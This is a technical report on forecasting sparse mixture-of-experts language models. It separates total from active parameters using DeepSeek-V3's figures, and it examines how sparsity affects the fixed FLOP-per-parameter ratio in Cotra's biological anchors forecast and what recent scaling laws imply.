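# Forecasting parameter count and computation per token in sparse expert models

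## Parameters, computation per token and expert routing

Compute-based forecasts of artificial intelligence use the amount of arithmetic in training to predict a date, such as the year in which AI systems match people across some range of tasks, or the speed of progress after that. They also depend on a claim about model size. For a long time the parameter count described size well enough, because a model's memory needs and its computation per token both rose in proportion to it, and some forecasts assumed that they always would. Sparse expert models, which most of the technical literature calls mixture-of-experts models, break this proportion because they store many parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. Forecasters therefore have to predict parameter count and computation per token separately.

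A language model is a program that predicts text. Its parameters are numbers, nearly all of them entries in large matrices, that are adjusted during training. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so lower is better. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 on that token, and one in four gives a loss of 1.4. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In this report, FLOPs measure the amount of computation, not the rate per second.

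### One number for two costs

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. To process a token, the chip multiplies each entry in a matrix by a number from the vector that represents the token and adds the product to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, so a matrix with a million entries needs two million FLOP. Since nearly all parameters are in such matrices, a dense model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

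The figure leaves something out. In the attention part of the model, each token's vector also meets the vectors of earlier tokens, and that arithmetic involves no stored parameters. Kaplan and colleagues write the full cost of a forward pass (one run from input to prediction) as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width,

where the width is the length of a token's vector. In a model of standard shape N is about 12 × layers × width², so the extra term, as a share of 2N, equals the context length divided by 12 times the width. For a model 8,192 numbers wide with 4,096 tokens of context, that is about 4%. The share shrinks as models grow: *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives that, at fixed proportions and a fixed context length, it falls with the cube root of N. Long contexts push the other way. At 98,304 tokens the same model would spend as much on the extra term as on its parameters.

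Training costs three times as much per token as running. After the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every matrix then takes part in two further products of the same size as the forward one, the first to find the changes for its own entries and the second to hand the signal down to the layer below. This adds 4N to the 2N. Over D training tokens the total is

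C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore costs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same budget could also pay for a smaller model and more tokens, or the reverse. The compute-optimal choice, in the definition that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives, is the pair of N and D with the lowest loss for that budget. Kaplan and colleagues left out of N the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, while later work counted them. For small models the difference matters a good deal, for large ones very little.

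N also determines how much memory a dense model needs. At two bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes and needs 200 billion FLOP per token, or one FLOP per byte. This ratio is the same for any dense model in that number format, so computation per token can be calculated from memory size. Both can also be calculated from the model's training compute and the number of tokens it was trained on.

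### Inside an expert layer

Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward block processes each token separately and, in most models, holds most of the parameters. An expert layer replaces this block with E separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a router that selects which experts process each token.

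The router is a small matrix with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's vector by each row and turns each result into a score. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. Suppose that E is 4, K is 2 and the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The experts with scores 0.9 and 0.6 run; the other two do no arithmetic at all for this token. The layer then divides the two surviving scores by their sum, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and adds the two outputs in those proportions. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the output for a token vector x is

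x + (outputs of the shared experts) + Σ gᵢ × Expertᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts,

with gᵢ as the weight of expert i. A shared expert is one that every token passes through whatever the router's scores. The attention blocks run for every token as well. The next token may go to quite different experts, and each expert layer has its own router, so the choice starts afresh at every layer. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts; router and experts learn together from the same training loss.

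Routers learn badly without some correction. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that their router kept settling on the same few experts. The imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts selected more often get more training and are then selected for even more tokens. This matters for parameter counts because experts that receive almost no tokens add to the total but contribute almost nothing. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-V3, mainly uses a different method. It gives each expert a small bias that affects whether the router selects it but not how much weight its output gets in the sum. After every training step, the bias goes down by 0.001 for overloaded experts and up by the same amount for underloaded ones.

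Now the costs. Write N for total parameters, everything the model stores, and A for active parameters, those that process one token. An expert that the router skips costs no computation in the forward pass and none in the backward pass. Running the model therefore takes about 2A FLOP per token, and training takes

C ≈ 6AD.

Memory use still grows with the total parameter count N. Users send the model many tokens at once, the router assigns those tokens to different experts, and no one can tell in advance which expert the next token will need, so all the experts have to stay in memory. Training needs even more memory, as engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA point out in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), because the chips must hold every expert's parameters, its gradients (the changes that the backward pass computes) and the running averages that the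 training algorithm keeps for each parameter.

### DeepSeek-V3 in numbers

DeepSeek-V3 is a good worked example because its developers published the whole design. According to the technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first three of its 61 layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, 8 of which run for each token.

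*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts parameters layer by layer, which allows a check of the two headline figures. The 257 experts in one layer hold 11.3 billion parameters, or 44 million each. For any token, 248 experts are unused in each of 58 layers, and 248 × 58 × 44 million is about 633 billion. Subtracting that from 671 billion leaves between 37 and 38 billion, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. The attention blocks have 187 million parameters per layer, or 11.4 billion in all, which is less than 2% of the parameters the model stores and about 30% of those it uses for a token. The nine experts that run in a layer together have exactly as many parameters as the feed-forward block in each of the first three layers. An expert layer therefore needs the same computation per token as an ordinary layer, apart from the small router, but stores nearly 29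 times as many feed-forward parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token, a ratio of about 18. NVIDIA's engineers also give a ratio of 18, though they start from 685 billion parameters, which includes an add-on module for predicting a second token ahead. Running the model takes 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP per token, or 0.11 FLOP per stored parameter, compared with 2 for a dense model. Training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; a dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ for the same tokens. The sparse model's weights fill as much memory as those of a dense model of the same size, about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A dense model with the same computation per token would fill only 74 gigabytes.

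For models the size of DeepSeek-V3 at moderate context lengths, the formula 6AD seems to be off by 10 to 20 percent, which is acceptable for forecasts that span several powers of ten. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company that built the model, reports training compute of about 250 billion FLOP per token with sequences of 4,096 tokens. The formula gives 222 billion, about a tenth too low. For a dense model with 405 billion parameters, the paper reports 2,448 billion FLOP per token and the formula gives 2,430 billion. For one with 72 billion parameters, the paper reports 394 billion and the formula gives 432 billion, which is slightly too high. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, accept 6AD as a good estimate. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts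 Architecture Optimization*, argue that it systematically underestimates training compute. The designs they compared use between 7 and 17 FLOP per active parameter on each training token, but these were small models with a context of 8,192 tokens, and attention accounts for the largest share of compute in such conditions.

Forecasts need to distinguish parameter count from computation per token, because a model with more parameters can use less computation. DeepSeek-V3 has two thirds more parameters than the 405-billion-parameter dense model but uses about a tenth of the computation per token.

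### Three ways to state sparsity

Researchers express the gap between total and active parameters in different ways, and the measures are easy to confuse. Abnar and colleagues define sparsity as the share of experts that are idle, (E − K) / E, although their abstract describes it as the share of parameters that are inactive. For DeepSeek-V3, the idle share of routed experts is 248 / 256, or 0.969, and the idle share of parameters is 1 − 37 / 671, or 0.945. The two values are close, but treating 0.969 as the share of inactive parameters would imply a total-to-active parameter ratio of 32, when the actual ratio is about 18.

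The difference comes from the parts that always run. Let F be the parameters that every token uses (attention, shared experts, embedding tables and ordinary feed-forward blocks) and let e be the size of one routed expert, added up over all layers. Then

N = F + E × e and A = F + K × e,

and the ratio N / A is smaller than E / K whenever F is above zero. In DeepSeek-V3, F is about 17 billion and e about 2.6 billion, so the eight chosen experts account for only a little over half of the active parameters. Abnar and colleagues accordingly treat one minus their sparsity as no more than a rough estimate of the active share.

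The share of inactive parameters equals 1 − 1 / r, where r is the ratio of total to active parameters. Some authors write "8x sparsity" when r is 8.

| Total-to-active ratio | Share of parameters inactive | FLOP per stored parameter per token, when running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 18.1 (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.945 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 0.067 |

The shares of inactive parameters cluster just below 1. A small increase, from 0.875 to 0.967, means almost four times as many stored parameters for the same computation. The ratio of total to active parameters is more convenient for forecasting because one can multiply by it directly.

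The two equations also show that N can grow with almost no change in A. Giving DeepSeek-V3 512 routed experts per layer instead of 256, with K still at 8, would raise N to about 1,325 billion and barely change A, so the ratio of N to A would rise from 18 to about 36. The equations set no upper limit on this ratio, so any limit must come from how much the additional experts reduce the loss or from the hardware that must hold them.

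### Where the design came from, and how to measure its gain

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but in the early versions the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it a layer inside a larger network, with a router that switches most experts off, and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The best published dense model on their language benchmark had 151 million parameters and performed 151 million multiply-and-add steps per word, one for each parameter, consistent with the 2N rule. The large model that used the least computation had 4.3 billion parameters and performed 8.9 million such steps per word. After ten passes over the data, it predicted the test text slightly better than the dense model. In a further series, they increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while holding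 computation roughly constant. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by 24%, which corresponds to a fall in loss of about 0.27.

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) brought expert layers to the transformer. Its translation model replaced every other feed-forward block with an expert layer, sent each token to at most two experts and reached 600 billion parameters. Increasing the parameter count by a factor of 16, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased the computation used for training by a factor of 3.6.

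A year later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, cut the number of experts used per token, K, to one and scaled up to a trillion parameters. They also stated the hypothesis behind this line of work, that the number of parameters matters independently of computation and should be scaled separately. In their tests, a sparse model trained up to seven times faster than T5-Base, a dense model with the same computation per token.

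Results of this kind are used to estimate a compute multiplier, the number of times more training compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. The multiplier depends heavily on which dense model is used for comparison. T5-Base is a weak baseline because it had not reached the loss that Fedus and colleagues set as a target by the end of its 100,000 training steps. T5-Large, a bigger dense model, reached it in 131 hours, while the fastest sparse model took 63 hours on the same hardware, making the sparse model about 2 times faster. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a sparse run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁴ with a multiplier of 2 and as 7 × 10²⁴ with a multiplier of 7.

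## The fixed ratio in the biological anchors forecast

The best-known compute-based forecast of AI is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large such a model would have to be, then estimated what it would cost to train with 2020 methods and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Sparse models matter for a different step, in which she derived the model's parameter count from the brain's computation.

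### The formula

For the scenarios that carry most of the weight in her forecast, Cotra calculates training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to handle as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model that means three or four words, according to a 2022 guide to the forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. P is the parameter count, and K × P^α is the number of data points, each one horizon long. H × K × P^α is therefore the length of the training run in subjective seconds, and multiplying by F converts this to FLOP.

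Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. The exponent is a compromise between learning theory, which mostly suggests that data needs rise in proportion to parameter count (an α of 1), and experiments such as those of Kaplan and colleagues, who found an exponent of 0.74. At 0.8, a model with eight times the parameters needs about 5.3 times the data (8^0.8).

One of her examples shows the formula at work. She asks what it would cost to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game takes a person hours, so she puts H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain and smaller than that of a mouse, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The data term is then 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, about 65 billion data points, and the whole product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,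 or $200 million at the prices she assumed for 2020. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her result.)

Cotra's central values for a transformative model are an F of 10¹⁶ and a P of 3 × 10¹⁴, which imply 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, about two per parameter. Since she was very unsure about H, she split the estimate into three hypotheses, with median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Putting the central values into the formula gives 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Her own medians, which come from full probability distributions, are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. They differ from the formula's results by factors of 2 to 20, and the effects of sparsity worked out below are mostly that size or smaller.

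The fixed ratio between computation and parameters affects about two thirds of the forecast. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three hypotheses just described, which she calls the neural network hypotheses. She put another 15% on two estimates that don't depend on model size. One is based on the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the other on the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome hypothesis, with 10%, uses the same formula as the neural network hypotheses but sets P at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. She reserved the last 10% for the chance that all these estimates are too low.

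### From computation to parameters

Cotra started from F because she considered computation more fundamental than parameter count and easier to compare across different kinds of model. Her central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten to get 10¹⁶, because she expected 2020 model designs to be less efficient than the brain.

She calculated P by dividing the model's computation by a fixed ratio of FLOP to parameters. A simple feed-forward network performs two operations per parameter, so doubling its parameters doubles its FLOP per forward pass. Convolutional networks, which process images, perform more FLOP per parameter because they apply the same small set of parameters at many positions, but their ratio also stays roughly constant as they grow. She found the same for recurrent networks and transformers. She estimated the ratio at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter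 per forward pass for typical designs.

She then estimated that a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second, based on three comparisons with humans. A synapse in the brain fires about 0.1 to 2 times per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4. Their reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, or closer to 100 for fighter pilots, which would mean 4 to 10 passes per second if each pass were an action.

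Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters for a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The midpoint of the FLOP-per-parameter range on a logarithmic scale is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, but Cotra chose about 30. She reasoned that models with fewer parameters need less training data, so researchers would try to get more computation out of each parameter. Her distribution for P is her distribution for F shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 30).

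This simplification has a larger effect than it seems to. With P equal to F / 30, one variable drops out and the formula becomes roughly

training FLOP ≈ 110 × H × F^1.8.

A model that uses ten times as much computation per second takes 63 times as much computation to train, because it also has ten times the parameters and needs 6.3 times the data. Cotra's wide uncertainty about P comes entirely from uncertainty about F. The distribution excludes models with the brain's computation and an unusually high or low number of parameters.

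She named two exceptions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, performed an enormous number of operations with few learned parameters. The other, GShard, a sparse translation model that Lepikhin and colleagues had published the month before, was at the opposite extreme. She described her ratio only as a rough empirical relationship.

The ratio was already rather high for the language models of 2020. A dense transformer performs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so it would have to process 15 tokens per second to reach her central figure of 30, which is more than her upper limit of 10 passes per second. At five tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, it reaches 10. DeepSeek-V3 performs 0.11 FLOP per stored parameter per token, below the bottom of her range of 1 to 100. At the same reading speed it reaches 0.55 FLOP per parameter per second, less than a fiftieth of her central figure.

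The ratio moved the opposite way from what Cotra expected. This seems to be because she held F constant, at a value based on the brain. With F fixed, the only way to reduce training computation for a given horizon is to reduce P. But developers don't have to match a given F. They want the lowest loss they can get within a budget, and Shazeer and colleagues had shown in 2017 that extra experts reduce the loss with almost no extra computation, so developers have reason to add parameters.

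Cotra's discussion of the genome hypothesis rests on the same view of what researchers want. A model with 750 million parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra doubted that anyone could design one quickly. She argued that if designs with so few parameters worked, researchers would already be using them to save on training. That seems a fair argument against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also shows that F and P are mathematically independent in her formula, so she could have drawn P from its own distribution in the neural network hypotheses too.

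### What a ratio of eight does to the estimate

Suppose the transformative model is sparse, with total parameters N equal to eight times its active parameters A. F scales with A, but the formula doesn't specify whether the model has to match the brain in computation or in stored parameters. It also doesn't specify whether the data requirement K × P^α rises with N or with A. Cotra didn't need to decide either question, because the options in each are equivalent for dense models.

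If F is held at 10¹⁶, as Cotra chose, active parameters stay at 3 × 10¹⁴ and total parameters rise to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The training run then needs 5.3 times as much data and compute if the data requirement depends on total parameters, but the same amount of both if it depends on active parameters.

If we now hold total parameters at 3 × 10¹⁴, on the view that the model needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, active parameters fall to about 4 × 10¹³ and F falls by a factor of eight. If the data requirement is unchanged, training compute also falls by a factor of eight. If the data requirement shrinks with the active count, training compute falls by a further factor of 5.3, or a factor of 42 in total.

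| Training compute relative to a dense model, for N / A = 8 and α = 0.8 | Data follows total parameters | Data follows active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's computation | 5.3 times higher | unchanged |
| Match the brain's synapses with total parameters | 8 times lower | 42 times lower |

For a total-to-active ratio r, the four entries are r^α, 1, 1 / r and 1 / r^(1+α). At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18, training compute would be 10 times higher, unchanged, 18 times lower or about 180 times lower. Sparsity can therefore make the forecast later or earlier, depending on two choices that the biological comparison does not determine.

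DeepSeek-V3 also shows that matching the brain by parameters and matching it by computation are now very different targets. Its 671 billion parameters are about 1/450 of Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴. At five tokens per second, it performs 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, about 1/27,000 of her 10¹⁶. A forecaster who tracks stored parameters would therefore estimate a remaining gap about 60 times smaller than one who tracks computation.

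The entry of 5.3 is hard to believe as a prediction. If a dense model with an F of 10¹⁶ would be transformative, the invention of expert layers can't raise the minimum compute needed, because developers could still train that dense model. They would use 5.3 times as much compute only if they got something better for it. If the data requirement follows active parameters, the estimate doesn't change, even though developers could add experts to the dense model and get a lower loss with the same data and about the same compute.

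This property of the forecast also came up in an online discussion of a post by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The post was about a study by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which found that training data should grow in proportion to parameter count, not with its 0.8 power. Jacob Hilton calculated that for a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones, the change in exponent multiplies the data by 100,000^0.2, or 10. He thought this would push Cotra's dates back by a few years. But the study had also shown how to get a better model from the same compute, which ought to bring the real date forward. nostalgebraist explained that the conflict arises because Cotra sets the parameter count from the computation needed to run the model. Her forecast therefore requires a model that takes enough computation to run, however good models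 that take less have become. He added that her distribution for the exponent was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above.

With an α of 1, the highest entry in the table becomes 8 times higher and the lowest becomes 64 times lower, but the disagreement about the sign remains.

The lower row has the opposite fault. Matching total parameters to synapses means counting a parameter in a mostly idle expert as equal to one that works on every token. Fedus and colleagues' comparisons, which give compute multipliers of about 2 to 7, don't support that. If Cotra needs a model as good as her dense one, the saving is the compute multiplier, which on those figures lies between "unchanged" and "8 times lower", and neither parameter count has to be matched to the brain. But those figures come from models vastly smaller than hers, and nobody knows whether the multiplier would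 be the same at 10¹⁴ parameters. Researchers can at least test whether the data requirement follows total or active parameters by measuring the best number of training tokens per active parameter at different levels of sparsity.

### Karnofsky's footnote and the replies

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised Cotra's report for general readers. His summary centres on the idea that a bigger "digital brain" can learn harder tasks but also needs more computation each time it runs. He compared models with animals by treating parameters as the counterpart of synapses. A mouse has about a trillion synapses, a human about 100 trillion, and GPT-3, the largest language model he counted, had 175 billion parameters. By that measure, GPT-3 was about a sixth the size of a mouse brain and less than 1% the size of a human brain.

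This compares stored parameters, while Cotra's formula starts from computation. The difference hardly matters for GPT-3, a dense model, but it does matter for sparse models. Karnofsky said in a footnote that he thought "we should disregard" sparse models for these purposes, but he did not explain why. Excluding them affected the comparison, because Fedus and colleagues published a sparse model with a trillion parameters in the same year, so AI had already reached the size of a mouse brain when measured by stored parameters.

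A reader who followed the footnote's link was alarmed by the abstract, which suggested that models could be about a thousand times larger for the same compute. He asked why this possibility was disregarded when it might bring transformative AI much closer. He added that the brain seems to work in a similar way, with different areas for vision, hearing and memory.

Karnofsky answered with an analogy, which he said reflected only his understanding of the technique. He saw a mixture of experts as several distinct models plus a procedure for dividing the work among them. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, since a larger model uses more compute per token and also needs more tokens. Training a hundred models, each one hundredth the size of a single large model, therefore takes 100 × (1/100)², or one hundredth, of the large model's compute. A human brain is about a hundred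 times the size of a mouse brain, so the sparse model is like a hundred mice in place of one human. It takes much less compute to train and is presumably much less able.

Another participant thought the mice were even worse off. In his version, one mouse is an overworked manager who sends each job to one or two of the other 99, and they must finish it immediately without consulting anyone. He granted that the brain is sparse and partly modular, but said that its distant regions communicate and signals circulate repeatedly, whereas the experts of 2021 worked in isolation during a single pass. He argued that this isolation was what kept their computation low, so any way of removing it would use up the compute saved. A third participant pointed out that if expert models were anywhere near a thousand times better, someone would already have built one that far surpassed GPT-3.

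The analogy is inaccurate because experts are parts of a shared model, not whole models. In DeepSeek-V3, nearly half of the active parameters are used for every token, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 8 of the 256 experts in each of the 58 expert layers, so the model doesn't correspond to any fixed set of small models.

The objection about communication is better, but it holds only within one layer, where the chosen experts do work separately, as the manager's mice do. The next layer's attention block combines their joint output with information from other tokens before passing it to another set of experts. An expert in layer 30 therefore works on a vector to which experts in all the earlier expert layers have contributed. When the model generates text, each token it produces also becomes input for later steps. The experts are much less connected than the parts of a brain, but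 the layers let them share information without giving up the savings in computation.

There was still some evidence for scepticism about expert models in 2022. One participant in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* said that Chinese laboratories had invested heavily in them and reported little of interest, while people who experimented with the largest dense models kept coming across new abilities. He suspected that the main appeal of expert models was a large parameter count to advertise. Another participant mentioned a Chinese model with 174 trillion parameters, 96,000 experts and only three layers. By Karnofsky's measure this model was larger than a human brain, but it was a technical demonstration, and no one in the discussion suggested that it was capable of much. Judging a model's ability from its total parameter count also requires knowing how it was trained and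 how much of it is used for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 later showed that expert models were worth building. DeepSeek reported that it outperformed Llama 3.1, Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters, on most benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation per token. Even so, the thousandfold increase in size that alarmed the reader greatly overstates the likely gain, since Fedus and colleagues measured compute multipliers of only about 2 to 7. The sceptics were right that a parameter in a sparse model is worth less than one in a dense model, but that did not justify leaving sparse models out of forecasts. The omission did not affect the estimate of when dense models would reach the brain's size, but it obscured the fact that sparse models broke the ratio on which that estimate depended.

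### Sparse firing in the brain

The forecast uses the brain as its standard of comparison throughout, and Cotra's figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters falls within her range for the number of human synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. This is only weak support for the ratio of 30, because the range is so wide that the ratio could be several times larger or smaller and P would still fall within it. A sparse model with eight times the parameters and the same F would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters, only 2.5 times the upper end of the range.

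Synaptic firing rates appear to be closer to a sparse model's parameter use than to a dense model's. If each synapse corresponds to a parameter and fires 0.1 to 2 times per second, a model running at human speed should use each parameter about that often. A dense model that reads five tokens per second uses each parameter five times per second. At the same speed, DeepSeek-V3 uses its average parameter 0.28 times per second and a parameter in a routed expert 0.16 times, both within the biological range.

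However, the share of the brain that is idle depends on how long one watches. During a reaction time of 250 milliseconds, between 2.5% and 50% of synapses would fire if none fired twice, which gives a total-to-active ratio of 40 to 2. Over ten seconds, nearly every synapse might fire at least once, and the brain would look dense. The brain has no obvious equivalent of the forward pass, which is a natural unit of time for a language model.

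Cotra's F already accounts for sparse firing, because she estimates a brain's computation from firing events rather than from the number of synapses alone. For the mouse, she goes from 10¹² synapses to 10¹² FLOP per second by assuming that its neurons fire about as often as human ones. F therefore corresponds to active parameters, and a forecaster who lowered it because most synapses are silent at any moment would count sparse firing twice.

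Comparing operations per connection gives the opposite result from comparing firing rates. With 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain performs 1 to 10 FLOP per synapse per second. The dense model at reading speed performs 10 per parameter and DeepSeek-V3 performs 0.55, so by this measure the brain is closer to a dense model. The two comparisons differ because Cotra's central figures imply that one firing event counts as several FLOP, perhaps ten, whereas one use of a parameter counts as two. The number of FLOP per firing event is among the least certain numbers in the forecast. Her range for the brain's computation is 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 0.01 to 100 FLOP per synapse per second. Both the dense model and DeepSeek-V3 fall within that range, as would models far sparser than DeepSeek-V3.

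## Whether a training budget determines both counts

Training compute is enough to predict the size of a dense model, provided its developers want the lowest loss for their budget. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study at DeepMind found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, described the loss as

L = e + a / N^α + b / D^β,

where e is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A budget of C = 6ND leaves one free choice, since more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where α × a / N^α equals β × b / D^β. If the two exponents are about equal, N and D both grow with the square root of the budget, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Then C = 120N², and N = √(C / 120).

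For 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, this rule gives 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. That parameter count is about a quarter of the model's 671 billion total parameters and four and a half times its 37 billion active parameters. The designer of an expert model also chooses the ratio of total to active parameters, and the budget equation C = 6AD doesn't include the total. The budget can fix both counts only if the loss at fixed compute is lowest at some particular ratio, which would mean that extra experts eventually stop helping.

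### Early laws for expert models

The first large studies suggested that a training budget might determine both parameter count and computation per token. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of routing tokens to experts. According to Abnar and colleagues' summary, expert models generally beat dense ones, but the advantage shrank as the underlying model grew. If that trend had continued, the largest models would have been dense, and one number would again have been enough to describe both counts.

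*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski et al., 2024) attributed part of the shrinking advantage to the design of Clark and colleagues' experiment. Clark and colleagues had trained all their models on the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones with less data per parameter, and had made each expert as large as a full feed-forward block. Krajewski and colleagues varied the length of training and split the experts into smaller ones, so that a router could combine several small experts using the same computation as one large one. With both changes, expert models outperformed dense models at every budget.

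These laws could not determine how many parameters a model should store for a given budget, because they held fixed some of the quantities that set computation per token, such as the number of experts that run. Abnar and colleagues varied total and active parameters separately.

### Fixed compute and no limit on size

The researchers trained models at five budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, on a public text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The share of idle experts, S, took seven values from 0 (a dense model) to 98%. Within one budget, the total parameter count, N, and S together determine the active count, which in turn determines how many tokens the model can be trained on. For each budget, they fitted a surface to the losses, quadratic in the logarithms of N and 1 / (1 − S), and looked for its lowest point.

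In the experiments, each level of sparsity had a best model size, as with dense models, because a smaller model has too little capacity and a larger one is trained on too few tokens. Loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest models trained. The best total parameter count rose with sparsity, while the best active count fell. Separate curves for each sparsity level, fitted without the surface, showed the same pattern.

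Abnar and colleagues write in their introduction that the active count of the best models falls as the training budget grows, but later they write that it rises. The plots and their captions support the later statement. At every fixed level of sparsity, a larger budget raised both the best total count and the best active count. The active count fell only when sparsity rose, and they seem to have confused the two effects in the introduction. The difference matters to forecasters because the introduction's version implies that computation per token would shrink as training runs grew.

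The researchers also fitted a single equation to all budgets. With their estimated coefficients it reads

L = 0.94 + 16,613 / N^0.596 + 5,456 / D^0.395 + 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.3 / ((1 − S)^0.160 × N^0.160).

The last term is close to 17.3 / A^0.16, because its two exponents are almost the same and (1 − S) × N is roughly the active count A. The term before it is 0.46 divided by the 0.167 power of the total-to-active ratio. The loss therefore depends on total parameters, active parameters and tokens, and a higher ratio lowers it for any given A and D.

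Solving the equation for the best model at 10²⁰ FLOP, with 1 − S treated as the active share, gives the following.

| Total-to-active ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 640 million | 0.64 billion | 26 billion | 2.59 |
| 8 | 410 million | 3.3 billion | 41 billion | 2.38 |
| 30 | 350 million | 10.6 billion | 47 billion | 2.30 |

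The budget nearly fixes the active count, which changes by less than a factor of two down the table. The total count grows by a factor of 17 and could grow further under the equation. At a ratio of 8, multiplying the budget by ten raises the best active count from 410 million to about 1.8 billion.

More recent evidence comes from a team at Amazon. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained 150 expert models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They measured sparsity as the share of inactive parameters, from 50% to 98%, so their figures convert directly to ratios between 2 and about 50. Their law has an extra variable, G, which is the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. With r for the total-to-active ratio, it is

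L = 0.31 + 8.46 / N^0.105 + 88.3 / D^0.207 + 0.18 × r^0.125 + 0.71 × r^0.557 / (N^0.170 × G^0.951).

Like Abnar and colleagues before them, Sarkar and colleagues found that, at every budget they examined, sparser models had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss, and the best sparsity was the highest one allowed.

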